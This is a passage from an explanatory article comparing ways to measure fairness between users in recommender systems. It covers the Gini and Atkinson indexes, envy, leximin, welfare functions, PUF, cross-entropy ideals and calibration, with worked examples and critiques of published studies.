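$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar x}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

System B from the first section, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, has an index of 0.16 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. By this standard, B is as good as a system that gives everyone 0.42, which is 16% below B's mean of 0.5. A larger $\varepsilon$ puts more weight on the lowest scores. At 1 or above, a single user with a score of zero raises the index to its maximum of 1, which is a serious drawback when most MovieLens users score zero.

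All three measures can favour a system that is worse for everybody. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, gives an example for the Gini index with four users:

| Scores | Gini | Standard deviation | Atkinson ($\varepsilon$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.027 |

Every user is worse off in the second row, but it has the better score in every column. This is the levelling-down objection again.

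### Would someone else's list be better?

Another approach borrows the idea of envy from economics. A user envies another if the other person's list would have served her better than her own. Suppose three users would get these scores from each other's lists:

| | Anna's list | Ben's list | Carla's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0 | **0.1** |

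Ben would gain 0.1 from Anna's list, so his envy is 0.1. Carla is the worst served, but nobody has a list she would like better, so she has no envy. An evaluator can average the envy over all users, or count the users whose envy exceeds a threshold.

The standard deviation counts Carla's low score as unfair even if her tastes are impossible to predict. Envy is a better measure in this respect, because if Ben would be better off with Anna's list, the system could have served him better with recommendations it was already making. But a lack of envy doesn't prove that the system serves everyone as well as it could. In the earlier example of ten users and three films, the tenth user liked only film C, and a model with too few numbers learned nothing about his taste. If it recommended films A and B to everyone, he would have no list to envy, though a slightly larger model would have served him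 perfectly.

Measuring envy properly requires knowing whether people would have liked items that the system never showed them. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) proposes testing this on a live system. At each step, the auditor shows a user either her own recommendations or another user's, and compares her reactions. The auditor needs the operator's cooperation and has to make sure that showing Ben the items chosen for Anna reveals nothing private about her.

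### Starting from the worst-off

Diaz argues that ranking systems by their mean score amounts to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average benefit. Evaluators seldom defend this choice. He suggests adding a measure based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which the best outcome is the one where the worst-off person does best. He points out that librarians' codes of ethics often include equal access, which is closer to Rawls's principle than to utilitarianism.

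Taken literally, the principle compares only the lowest score in each system. This rarely works in recommendation, because nearly every system fails somebody completely. Diaz compared 21 recommenders on each of three datasets (films, beers and books), and all 21 tied on every dataset.

He therefore uses leximin, which ranks the system with the higher lowest score first and breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest scores, and so on. It ranks scores of (0, 0.3, 0.4) above (0, 0.1, 0.9), although the second set has the higher mean. Unlike the Gini index, leximin always ranks a system higher if it improves one user's score and leaves the others unchanged.

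Leximin left no ties in any of the three datasets and ranked the recommenders similarly to the mean. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.68 for films, 0.77 for beers and 0.91 for books. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 systems, leximin and the mean disagreed on about 34 for films, 24 for beers and nine for books. Choosing between the two principles often makes no practical difference, but it changed the result of about a sixth of the film comparisons.

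When many users score zero, leximin ranks systems mostly by how few such users they have. On a set of search queries, leximin applied to NDCG@10 gave almost exactly the same ranking of systems (tau 0.99) as the share of queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten. That share is a much simpler measure and is easy to explain to a manager or regulator.

Leximin also gives the worst-off person absolute priority. It would rank a system higher for raising the lowest score from 0.10 to 0.11, even if a thousand other users fell from 0.9 to 0.2. Diaz offers a softer version that averages each user's score with the next few in the sorted list before comparing systems. Averaging over more users gradually turns leximin into the ordinary mean. He presents both as additions to the mean, and accepts that a company trying to maximize engagement may reasonably prefer the mean.

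### Lorenz curves and welfare functions

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, look at every part of the distribution instead of only the bottom. They sort users from worst-off to best-off and add up their benefits one at a time. The running total forms a generalized Lorenz curve. Here are the totals for systems A and B from the first section and for two systems that treat everyone the same:

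| Users counted, worst-off first | System A (all 0.5) | System B | All 0.1 | All 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

One system dominates another if its total is never lower and is higher at least once. A dominates B, and B dominates the system that gives everyone 0.1. The Gini index also ranks A above B, but it ranks B below the system that gives everyone 0.1. This is because economists compute the index from the ordinary Lorenz curve, which divides each total by the grand total and so doesn't show how much there was to share.

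The last system, which gives everyone 0.3, is better than B for the bottom three users taken together, but B is better once the evaluator counts the bottom four or more, so neither dominates the other. Do and colleagues consider a set of recommendations unfair only if another feasible set dominates it, taking users and item suppliers together. That usually leaves several fair options, and the operator has to choose among them.

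An operator can do so with a welfare function, which adds up the users' benefits after transforming them so that gains at the bottom count for more. The paper uses $x^\alpha$ when the parameter $\alpha$ is positive, $\log x$ when it is zero and $-x^\alpha$ when it is negative. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to welfare, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.05. The choice of $\alpha$ settles the comparison between B and the system that gives everyone 0.3:

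| $\alpha$ | Welfare of B | Welfare of all at 0.3 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.24 | 2.74 | B |
| 0 | −5.51 | −6.02 | B |
| −1 | −24.2 | −16.7 | All at 0.3 |

An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the same ranking as the mean, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the results approach leximin. Do and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ below 1, maximizing welfare never produces a dominated set of recommendations, as long as both users and items have some weight. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) develops a related method in which a user's weight depends on her position from worst-off to best-off.

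Penalizing inequality directly gives no such guarantee. On a dating service, for example, users benefit both from the people they see and from being shown to others. Do and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty on unequal benefits can make every user of such a service worse off, and in the limit leaves everyone with nothing.

Their experiments also show that helping the worst-off can greatly reduce total benefit. In a simulated service that suggests mutual followers to 13,000 Twitter users, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −5 raised the combined benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280. Total benefit fell from about 17,000 to 6,400, a loss of about 66 units for each unit the worst-off tenth gained. This is an extreme setting, and milder ones reduce the total less. The experiments also treated the algorithm's estimates of what people want as correct, so users whose tastes it misjudged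 might not have gained at all.

In an experiment with 1,900 Last.fm listeners, the welfare method had a slightly higher Gini index than a rival method. The worst-off listeners did about equally well under both, and the extra inequality arose because better-off listeners gained more under the welfare method. An evaluator who looked only at the Gini index would have chosen the rival method.

### How unevenly Twitter distributed attention

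On a social network, users also write the items that the system recommends. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (2022), Lazovich, Belli and colleagues measured how evenly Twitter, now X, distributed attention among users who post. Most of the researchers worked at the company. They chose measures of inequality between individuals partly because companies often lack reliable demographic data, and partly because many interacting models determine what people see, which makes it hard to audit any one of them for group bias.

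Their data covered more than 100 million people who had at least one follower and posted in August 2021. They counted the likes, replies, profile clicks, two kinds of shares, and views that each author received, where a view meant that at least half of a tweet was on screen for half a second. The Gini index was above 0.95 for every kind of attention. The top 1% of authors received over 70% of it, so the average author in that group got at least 230 times as much as the average author outside it.

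Equal attention would be a strange goal, since people choose whom to follow and some authors post far more than others. The figures are monthly totals for each author, so authors who posted twice and 500 times would look unequal even if each tweet had the same number of readers. Comparing parts of the system is more informative. Recommendations of tweets from accounts that readers already followed spread attention more evenly than recommendations from accounts they didn't follow. Among authors with few followers, attention from non-followers was especially uneven, while among the most-followed authors, attention from followers and non-followers was about equally uneven.

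Lazovich and colleagues think this happens because tweets are often recommended to strangers through the author's followers, for example when a follower likes a tweet. Each new follower can therefore expose the author's tweets to all of that follower's own followers. The researchers could not separate this effect from that of the ranking algorithms.

They also judged the measures on how easy they were to understand, how stable they were and how well they distinguished between distributions. The share held by the top 1% or 10% did best overall. A change of 0.02 in a Gini index means little to most people, but anyone can understand that the top 1% of authors get 70% of the attention. The ratio of the top 20% to the bottom 20% couldn't be calculated for any kind of attention except views, because the bottom 20% had received nothing and this meant dividing by zero.

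These measures cannot show whether women or minority authors get less attention. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) followed up on this with Twitter data in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. They recommend inequality measures as a stand-in for average gaps between groups when those gaps cannot be measured directly. In their data, inequality of attention correlated with average gaps between groups, but only weakly with worst-case demographic bias. The results of *Stairway to Fairness* give less support for such substitutes, although on the Gini and Atkinson indexes, the run that scored best for individuals also scored best for groups in all three of its datasets.

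*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an outside audit of X before the 2024 US election, found an average Gini index above 0.45 for tweets from accounts that readers did not follow. Inequality was highest in what right-leaning users saw. The figure is lower than the one from Twitter's own data, but that data included millions of authors whom almost nobody read, while an outside audit can count only the tweets its own accounts see. The difference therefore does not show that the platform had become more equal.

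### Comparing only similar users

The oldest definition of individual fairness in machine learning, from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a system to treat *similar* people similarly. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) point out that existing measures of fairness between users, including the standard deviation, the Gini index and envy, ignore how similar the users are. If one user watches only popular films and another has a short viewing history and narrow tastes, they have no reason to expect equally accurate recommendations, but these measures count any difference in accuracy as unfair.

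An existing measure called UF checks whether similar users get similar items, not whether the users like those items. If two users with the same history got the same ten films, the result would count as fair under UF even if only one of them enjoyed the films. A system that gave them different films could score worse, even if both users enjoyed what they got.

The paper's own measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), multiplies the gap in accuracy between two users by their similarity and averages the result over all pairs:

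$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u<u'} sim(u,u')\,\big|S(u)-S(u')\big|$$

Here $m$ is the number of users, $S(u)$ is the accuracy of user $u$'s list, and the similarity $sim(u,u')$ runs from 0 to 1. The sum here includes each pair once, but the formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, which would double the score and allow it to exceed 1.

Suppose Anna and Ben have a similarity of 0.8, and Carla has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Two systems produce the same three scores but give them to different people:

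| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Standard deviation | Gini | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Second system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The first system's unfairness is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.08. The second system is three times as unfair by this measure because Ben, who resembles Anna, gets a much worse list than she does.

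If every pair of users had a similarity of 1, PUF would be the average gap between two users' scores. For system B, that is 4.8/10 = 0.48. The Gini index uses the same gaps but divides them by the mean score.

### What the tests found

Rampisela and colleagues compared PUF with the older measures on four datasets: music from Last.fm, short videos from QK-video and two versions of MovieLens. They trained seven recommenders, from nearest neighbours to neural networks, and computed similarity from the items in users' training records.

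PUF's ranking of the recommenders was closest to the standard deviation's, with a tau of at least 0.62. It never agreed with UF on which recommender was fairest. Envy was common on QK-video, where 39% to 91% of users, depending on the algorithm, would have gained more than 0.05 from someone else's list. Because there were more than 3,500 lists to compare, some of these users presumably found a better one by chance.

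PUF tended to rank the most accurate recommenders as the least fair. On QK-video, item-based nearest neighbours had the best PUF score but an NDCG of 0.009, compared with 0.038 for the most accurate algorithm. About 96% of users given the nearest-neighbour recommendations got no relevant video in their list of ten, so there was little difference between users for PUF to measure. Like the other measures of spread, PUF can therefore rate a recommender as fair when it serves almost everyone equally badly.

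The researchers also ran artificial tests in which they knew what the answer should be. They gave every user a list of relevant items, then replaced these lists with irrelevant ones for 10% of users at a time. A measure of unevenness should peak when half the users have good lists and half have bad ones, and return to zero when all the lists are bad. PUF and the standard deviation did this. The Gini index kept getting worse as more users lost their good lists, and UF hardly moved.

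In another test, they assigned the smallest accuracy gaps to the most similar pairs, then did the reverse. PUF stayed close to zero in the first case and rose in the second, though it never reached 0.2. UF was about 0.8 in both cases. PUF also took under 40 seconds per recommender, while UF and the envy measures took between four and 34 minutes.

These tests confirm that PUF responds to both accuracy and similarity, as its designers intended. They do not show that people would call a system with a lower PUF fairer. Testing that would require a study of users.

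The low values come from averaging over every pair. On QK-video, PUF was at most 0.0003 for all seven recommenders, because most pairs of users had almost nothing in common. Dwork's definition limits the gap for every pair, so a few thousand very similar pairs with large gaps would violate it badly, but averaging them with millions of dissimilar pairs would leave PUF close to zero. An evaluator could avoid this by dividing by the sum of the similarities instead of the number of pairs, which would give the typical gap between similar people. In the example with Anna, Ben and Carla, the scores would then be 0.23 and 0.72.

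### Who is similar to whom?

Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single true measure of how similar two users are, and they tried two common formulas, Jaccard similarity and cosine similarity. Jaccard similarity is 1 minus the Jaccard distance, computed here on users' records instead of their lists. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the two users' totals. Neither the choice of formula nor adding information about the items, such as genre, made a real difference to how PUF ranked the recommenders.

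Both formulas, however, use recorded behaviour and give a lower similarity to people whose records differ in length. Suppose Anna has liked 500 films and Ben only five, all of which Anna liked too. Their Jaccard similarity is 5/500 = 0.01, and their cosine similarity is $5/\sqrt{500 \times 5} = 0.1$. PUF would give almost no weight to a gap between them, even though Anna shares every taste Ben has shown. Someone who puts accuracy first would approve, since the system has far less data on Ben. But Ben's record may be short because his recommendations were bad, a problem that also arises when comparisons are limited to equally active users.

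The same problem arises with unusual tastes. In the earlier example, 900 mainstream users have an NDCG of 0.40 and 100 niche users have an NDCG of 0.20. If users within each group are identical and the two groups share no items, every pair of users has either a similarity of zero or a gap of zero. PUF is then exactly zero, its best possible score, even though the niche users get lists half as good. To count that gap, an evaluator would have to decide that the two kinds of user are alike in some way that matters more than taste, for example because they pay the same subscription, and couldn't decide that from viewing records alone.

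## The view that fair shares need not be equal shares

The Gini index and the standard deviation give their best scores when every user benefits equally. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019) reject that target in *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, arguing that a fair recommender distributes its benefits according to "merits and needs", which may call for unequal shares. For example, paying members might merit better recommendations than free members, and new users might need more help than regular users. Other researchers want recommendations to reflect each user's tastes, or service quality to increase with how much a user's data contributes to the system.

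### Distance from a chosen ideal

To use Deldjoo and colleagues' measure, the evaluator first divides users into groups and decides what share of the total benefit each group should get. The measure, generalized cross-entropy, gives the distance between this ideal and the actual shares:

$$I = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left[\sum_j p_f(a_j)^{\alpha}\, p(a_j)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

Here $p_f(a_j)$ is the fair share for group $a_j$, $p(a_j)$ is its actual share, and $\alpha$ is a setting that can be any number except 0 and 1. The researchers set $\alpha$ to −1 and ignore the minus sign of the result, which simplifies the formula to

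$$|I| = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_j \frac{p(a_j)^2}{p_f(a_j)} - 1\right]$$

The result is 0 when the actual shares match the ideal.

Their worked example has three free and three paying members, who each get a list of three items. The first recommender finds three liked items for the free members and seven for the paying members, so the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. If the ideal is an equal split, the score is ½ × (0.09/0.5 + 0.49/0.5 − 1) = 0.08. If paying members should get two thirds of the benefit, it is ½ × (0.09/0.333 + 0.49/0.667 − 1) = 0.0025, which is almost perfectly fair. The example also includes two other recommenders:

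| | Liked items, free members | Liked items, paying members | Score, equal ideal | Score, one-third to two-thirds ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 0.0800 | 0.0025 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Third | 7 | 9 | 0.0078 | 0.0244 |

The third recommender finds more liked items for both groups than either of the others, but it doesn't have the best score under either ideal. The measure compares shares and ignores amounts, so the levelling-down objection applies to it too.

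The same problem appears in real data. The researchers tested seven recommenders on toy and game ratings from about 1,000 Amazon customers, split into four groups by activity. Under an ideal that gives 70% of the benefit to the most active quarter and 10% to each of the others, the fairest of the seven was a program that picked toys at random. Its mean NDCG was 0.0005 for the most active customers and rounded to zero for everyone else. User-based nearest neighbours was the most accurate recommender for all four groups, but ranked fourth for fairness.

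An ideal share can also be wrong if it ignores group sizes. Deldjoo and colleagues applied the measure to the winning entry in a 2017 contest to recommend candidates for jobs on Xing. They set the ideal share for premium members at two thirds, and concluded that the entry did not favour these members as it should, because they got only 11.7% of the places. But random picks gave premium members 9.6%, which suggests that they made up about a tenth of the candidates and already appeared more often than by chance. For premium members to fill two thirds of the places, each would have to appear about 19 times as often as each regular member.

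The measure's flexibility makes it easy to abuse. An operator whose paying members already get 70% of the benefit could declare two thirds to be the fair share and report a score of 0.0025. Publishing the chosen fair share and the reasons for it before the test would make this harder.

### A list in proportion to a viewer's tastes

In a 2018 paper called *Calibrated Recommendations*, Harald Steck of Netflix applied the idea of fair proportions to a single user's recommendations. He argues that if someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of her recommendations should be romances and 30% action films.

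A system that maximizes accuracy may recommend no action films to this viewer. If it knows only how often she watches each genre, guessing romance every time is right 70% of the time. Guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Knowing which films are popular doesn't necessarily change this. Steck estimated from MovieLens data that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely a choice as the tenth. This viewer is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance is a better guess than the top action film.

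Steck measures how far a list departs from the user's history with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$C = \sum_g p(g)\,\log\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the user's history, and $\tilde q(g)$ is its share of the list, moved 1% of the way towards $p(g)$ so that a missing genre does not make the result infinite. For the viewer with a 70:30 history, lists of ten score as follows:

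| Romances : action films | 10 : 0 | 9 : 1 | 8 : 2 | 7 : 3 | 6 : 4 | 5 : 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Leaving out a genre altogether is by far the worst error, and it happens in practice. For the tenth of MovieLens users with the worst-calibrated lists, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched but almost none of their top 50 recommendations.

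To correct this, Steck's program re-ranks the recommendations by building a new list one film at a time. At each step it adds the film that maximizes $(1-\lambda)$ times the total predicted score minus $\lambda$ times the miscalibration. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on calibration. In tests on about 140,000 MovieLens users, the results for lists of ten were:

| $\lambda$ | Recall | Miscalibration |
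|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Nearly a third of the miscalibration disappeared with no measurable loss of recall, and 60% with a loss of 5%. Removing most of the rest reduced recall by more than half.

Steck describes calibration as fairness to a user's various interests, as opposed to fairness between people. It can affect fairness between people when several share an account, because the interests of whoever watches least are the most likely to disappear from the list. But calibration depends only on genres. For a user whose history is 70% romance and 30% action, seven good romances and three bad action films would be a perfectly calibrated list, so two users can both have perfect calibration and very different NDCG scores.

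Calibration may also confine people to what they already watch, so Steck suggests mixing a small share of every genre into the target. In a catalogue with ten genres, giving this mix a weight of 10% would change the viewer's target to 64% romance, 28% action and 1% for each of the other eight genres.

The 2025 survey *Calibrated Recommendations* covers 53 papers on calibration. Most are about films or music, and few include tests on live systems.

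### Matching a taste for hits or rarities

Some people mostly want hits and others mostly want obscure items. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a system matches each user's preference for popular or obscure items. The music study by Kowald and colleagues compared the average popularity of recommended artists with the average in users' records, but averages can hide a mismatch. Suppose half of Anna's songs have 1,000 listeners each and half have 10, and the system recommends only songs with 505. The averages are equal, but none of the recommended songs is close in popularity to anything she plays.

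Schirmer and colleagues compare the whole distributions instead. For a chosen share $\tau$, such as 0.2, the evaluator finds the popularity level that a share $\tau$ of the recommended items do not exceed. The evaluator then finds the share of items in the user's history, $\hat\tau$, that do not exceed the same level. The popularity calibration error is the average squared difference over $m$ such levels:

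$$\text{error} = \frac{(\tau_1 - \hat\tau_1)^2 + \dots + (\tau_m - \hat\tau_m)^2}{m}$$

Half of Anna's songs have fewer than 505 listeners, so $\hat\tau$ is 0.5 at every level. With levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, her error is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.05, compared with 0 for a perfect match.

The researchers reduce the error by adjusting the internal calculations of a trained neural recommender. They estimate whether each user's recommendations are too popular or too obscure, then push the model in the opposite direction. On four datasets of films, beers and location check-ins, this cut the error by 4% to 16% at settings that lowered NDCG by no more than 10%. Pushing every user's recommendations away from popular items by the same amount more than doubled the error on two of the datasets. Recommendations were already about as popular as users' own choices in the check-in data, and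 somewhat less popular in the other three datasets, so a uniform push could easily overshoot.

This result complicates the case for reducing popularity bias for every user, since someone who likes hits may get a worse list. But matching each user's taste hardly changed the overall popularity of the recommendations, so it would probably do little to help obscure artists as a group. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that an artist's popularity can reflect structural inequality, such as the historical under-representation of women.

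### Equal shares for women authors, or each reader's own share?

*Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2021) examines this problem using data on books. Among books whose author's gender could be identified, women had written 22.7% of those in the Library of Congress catalogue and 37.7% of those in data from Goodreads. Women's books made up 48.2% of what Goodreads users had rated or added to their shelves. Any of these figures, or 50%, might be the fair share for women authors, and the researchers say they cannot determine from their data which is right.

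Individual readers also differed widely in their share of books by women. The average share was between 39% and 45%, depending on the dataset, with a standard deviation of at least 25 percentage points. When trained on implicit data, most of the algorithms reproduced much of this variation, so people who read more books by women were also recommended more of them.

The researchers then re-ranked the recommendations in three ways. Two methods aimed for equal numbers of men and women. The cruder one went down the original list once and permanently discarded any book that would make the imbalance worse. The other filled each place with the highest-ranked remaining book that would not make the imbalance worse, so it could return to books it had skipped. The third method worked like the second but aimed for each reader's past proportion.

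They measured accuracy by hiding one book per reader and scoring 1 if it came first in the new list, ½ if it came second, and so on. The 2019 preprint gives the loss for each algorithm. Averaged over the four algorithms trained on implicit data, the losses were:

| | Equal shares, single pass | Equal shares, with return to skipped books | Reader's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
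| BookCrossing | 13.5% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Goodreads | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

When the tests on explicit ratings are included, following each reader's own share reduced accuracy less than the better equal-share method did in 18 of 20 comparisons. The method also mattered, since the single-pass version lost nearly twice as much accuracy as the other version with the same target.

However, the test gives the third method a built-in advantage. The hidden book comes from the reader's own history, so a list with the same proportions as that history is more likely to include it. The test cannot detect whether someone who mostly reads books by men would also enjoy more books by women.

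### When the past is not a fair guide

Calibration treats a user's history as evidence of what she wants, but that history also depends on what she has had the chance to choose. Suppose a reader would pick equal numbers of books by women and men if she saw equal numbers, but bookshops have always shown her three by women for every seven by men. Books by women then make up 30% of her history. A calibrated recommender shows her the same share, she chooses from what she sees, and a year later the share in her history is still 30%. The system would appear perfectly calibrated while preserving the shops' bias.

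An equal split would break this cycle, but it would also override the preference of another reader who has seen plenty of books by women and still prefers a 30% share. The two readers' records look the same, but an operator could distinguish them by randomly varying the proportions in their lists for a while and observing what they choose. If the first reader's choices change with the proportions and the second reader's stay near 30%, only the second has a settled preference that calibration should respect.

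### Better service for users who contribute more

In October 2026, Zhang, Fang and Sun proposed a different basis for unequal shares in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*. They argue that groups of users who contribute more to training should get recommendations at least as good as those given to groups who contribute less, and that users who contribute about equally should get about equally good recommendations.

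Their contribution score combines three quantities that they record while training an ordinary recommender: how many interactions the user has, how well the model fits those interactions, and how strongly those interactions affect the model's parameters. The researchers put all three on a common scale, average them, and divide users into ordered groups by the result.

They then compute two fairness scores. One measures whether the groups' accuracy follows the order of their contributions:

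$$\text{UGF} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the groups' average contributions and their average NDCG. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are reversed, and 0.5 if they are unrelated. The second fairness score equals the variance of NDCG among the users within a group, averaged over the groups, so lower is better.

Suppose three groups, ordered from lowest to highest contribution, have average NDCGs of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The first score, a rank correlation, is 1. It would also be 1 if the averages were 0.01, 0.35 and 0.90, because it depends only on their order. If all three groups averaged 0.35, the system would satisfy the stated principle, which requires only that higher contributors do no worse than lower ones. But the rank correlation would be undefined, so the score cannot be used to identify equal service as fair.

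Part of the argument for this proposal is about incentives. Zhang and colleagues imagine identical users who each choose how much data to supply. Supplying data is a burden to the user, but it improves the system's total performance, with diminishing returns. If all users share this performance equally, each bears the full burden of supplying her own data but gets only a small part of the improvement. If shares are proportional to contributions, supplying more also increases her share. The researchers prove that everyone then supplies more data and total performance is higher.

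The proof does not show that users are better off, because total performance leaves out what they give up to supply the data. In this model, each user gains partly by reducing other people's shares, which leads them all to supply more than would be best for the group. The model also treats performance as a fixed amount to divide among users, although accuracy is not fixed in this way. Since the users are identical, they all make equal contributions and receive equal shares, so the proof cannot show what would happen to people who have less to contribute.

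### Does this kind of fairness cost accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues trained recommenders with a penalty for each kind of unfairness. They tried ten weights for each penalty, or 100 combinations, using a neural recommender called DeepFM on a small MovieLens dataset with 943 users. Accuracy, measured by NDCG, peaked at 0.3444 with a weight of 0.01 on equality within groups and no weight on the order of the groups. High weights reduced it by about 5% to 10%. The researchers concluded that neither kind of fairness can improve without reducing accuracy.

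One dataset and one model cannot support such a general claim. The researchers also base it on the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither of two scores can improve without worsening the other. Results on the frontier involve a trade-off by definition, but an ordinary recommender may not be on it. Accuracy peaked at a small fairness weight instead of at zero, which hints that this recommender may not have been.

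The differences are also small compared with the noise. In the paper's main tests, five runs of DeepFM on the same data without any fairness penalty had a standard deviation of 0.023 in NDCG, or 7% of the mean. An average of five such runs would still have a standard error of about 3%, and the best of 100 noisy results is likely to be partly due to chance.

The main tests are better evidence that the penalties reduce accuracy. They compared three models on three datasets, with and without the penalties. In all nine cases, both fairness scores improved and NDCG fell. The drop was between 0.4% and 7% in eight cases and 15% in the other. But the researchers had chosen the settings using a score that rewards both fairness and accuracy, so some loss of accuracy was likely. The results show that this method usually reduces accuracy a little, but not that every method must.

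### Who counts as a contributor?

One objection to rewarding contribution is that it helps people whom the system already serves well, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues found that active Amazon customers got much better recommendations than everyone else. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without penalties, however, groups with higher contribution scores tended to get better recommendations in only four of nine cases. In those four cases, the penalty reinforced an existing advantage, and in the other five it pushed the system towards creating one.

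The contribution score is also a doubtful guide to who deserves a reward. Unlike the removal tests by Meister and colleagues, it does not measure whether a user's data improves other users' recommendations. It gives credit to users whose choices the model already predicts well, and someone with rare tastes may lose credit because the model fits her badly. Yet Liu and colleagues found that data from active users with niche tastes improved recommendations the most.

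Zhang and colleagues accept that a low score may simply mean that someone is new, has limited access or values privacy. They say that service for such users should not fall below a reasonable minimum, but their training formula does not include one. Without that minimum, Ben could get a poor list because he has rated only five films, use the system less as a result, and fall further behind. The promise of better recommendations later is a weak incentive if the first ones are too poor to keep him using the system.

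A rule based on contribution can also widen gaps between demographic groups without using any demographic data. In the earlier example, more men than women were heavy users. If the operator raises heavy users' NDCG from 0.40 to 0.45 as a reward, the NDCG gap between men and women grows from 0.06 to 0.075.

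## Whether the measures capture what they claim to

Whether a recommender appears to treat its users fairly can depend entirely on which formula the evaluator picks. In 2026 tests by Rampisela and colleagues of seven recommenders on four datasets, the most accurate recommenders were mostly the least fair by the standard deviation of users' scores, but mostly the fairest by the Gini index. Both formulas used the same lists and scores, so whether fairness conflicted with accuracy depended on the choice of formula.

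### Opposite rankings of the same lists

The study compared rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, an evaluator takes every pair of recommenders and checks whether two measures put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Seven recommenders make 21 pairs. If two measures agree on the order of 15 pairs and disagree on six, tau is (15 − 6)/21 = 0.43. Reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings usually have a tau near 0.

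Between the standard deviation and the accuracy measures, tau ranged from −1 to −0.52, which means that they disagreed on at least 16 of the 21 pairs. Between the Gini index and the accuracy measures, it ranged from 0.43 to 1. Here are three of the recommenders on the short-video data from QK-video:

| | Mean NDCG | Standard deviation | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.973 |
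| Bayesian Personalised Ranking | 0.029 | 0.106 | 0.934 |
| Neighbourhood-enriched Contrastive Learning | 0.038 | 0.119 | 0.912 |

Lower values are fairer in the last two columns. Going down the table, accuracy rises, the standard deviation gets worse and the Gini index gets better.

For example, suppose a share $p$ of users get one hit each (a liked item in their list) and the rest get none. The mean number of hits is $p$. The variance is $p(1-p)^2$ from the users with a hit plus $(1-p)p^2$ from the others, for a total of $p(1-p)$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the Gini index, only pairs with one user from each group differ in hits. The double sum includes $2p(1-p)n^2$ of these pairs, and dividing by $2n^2p$ gives an index of $1-p$.

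| Share of users with a hit | Standard deviation | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

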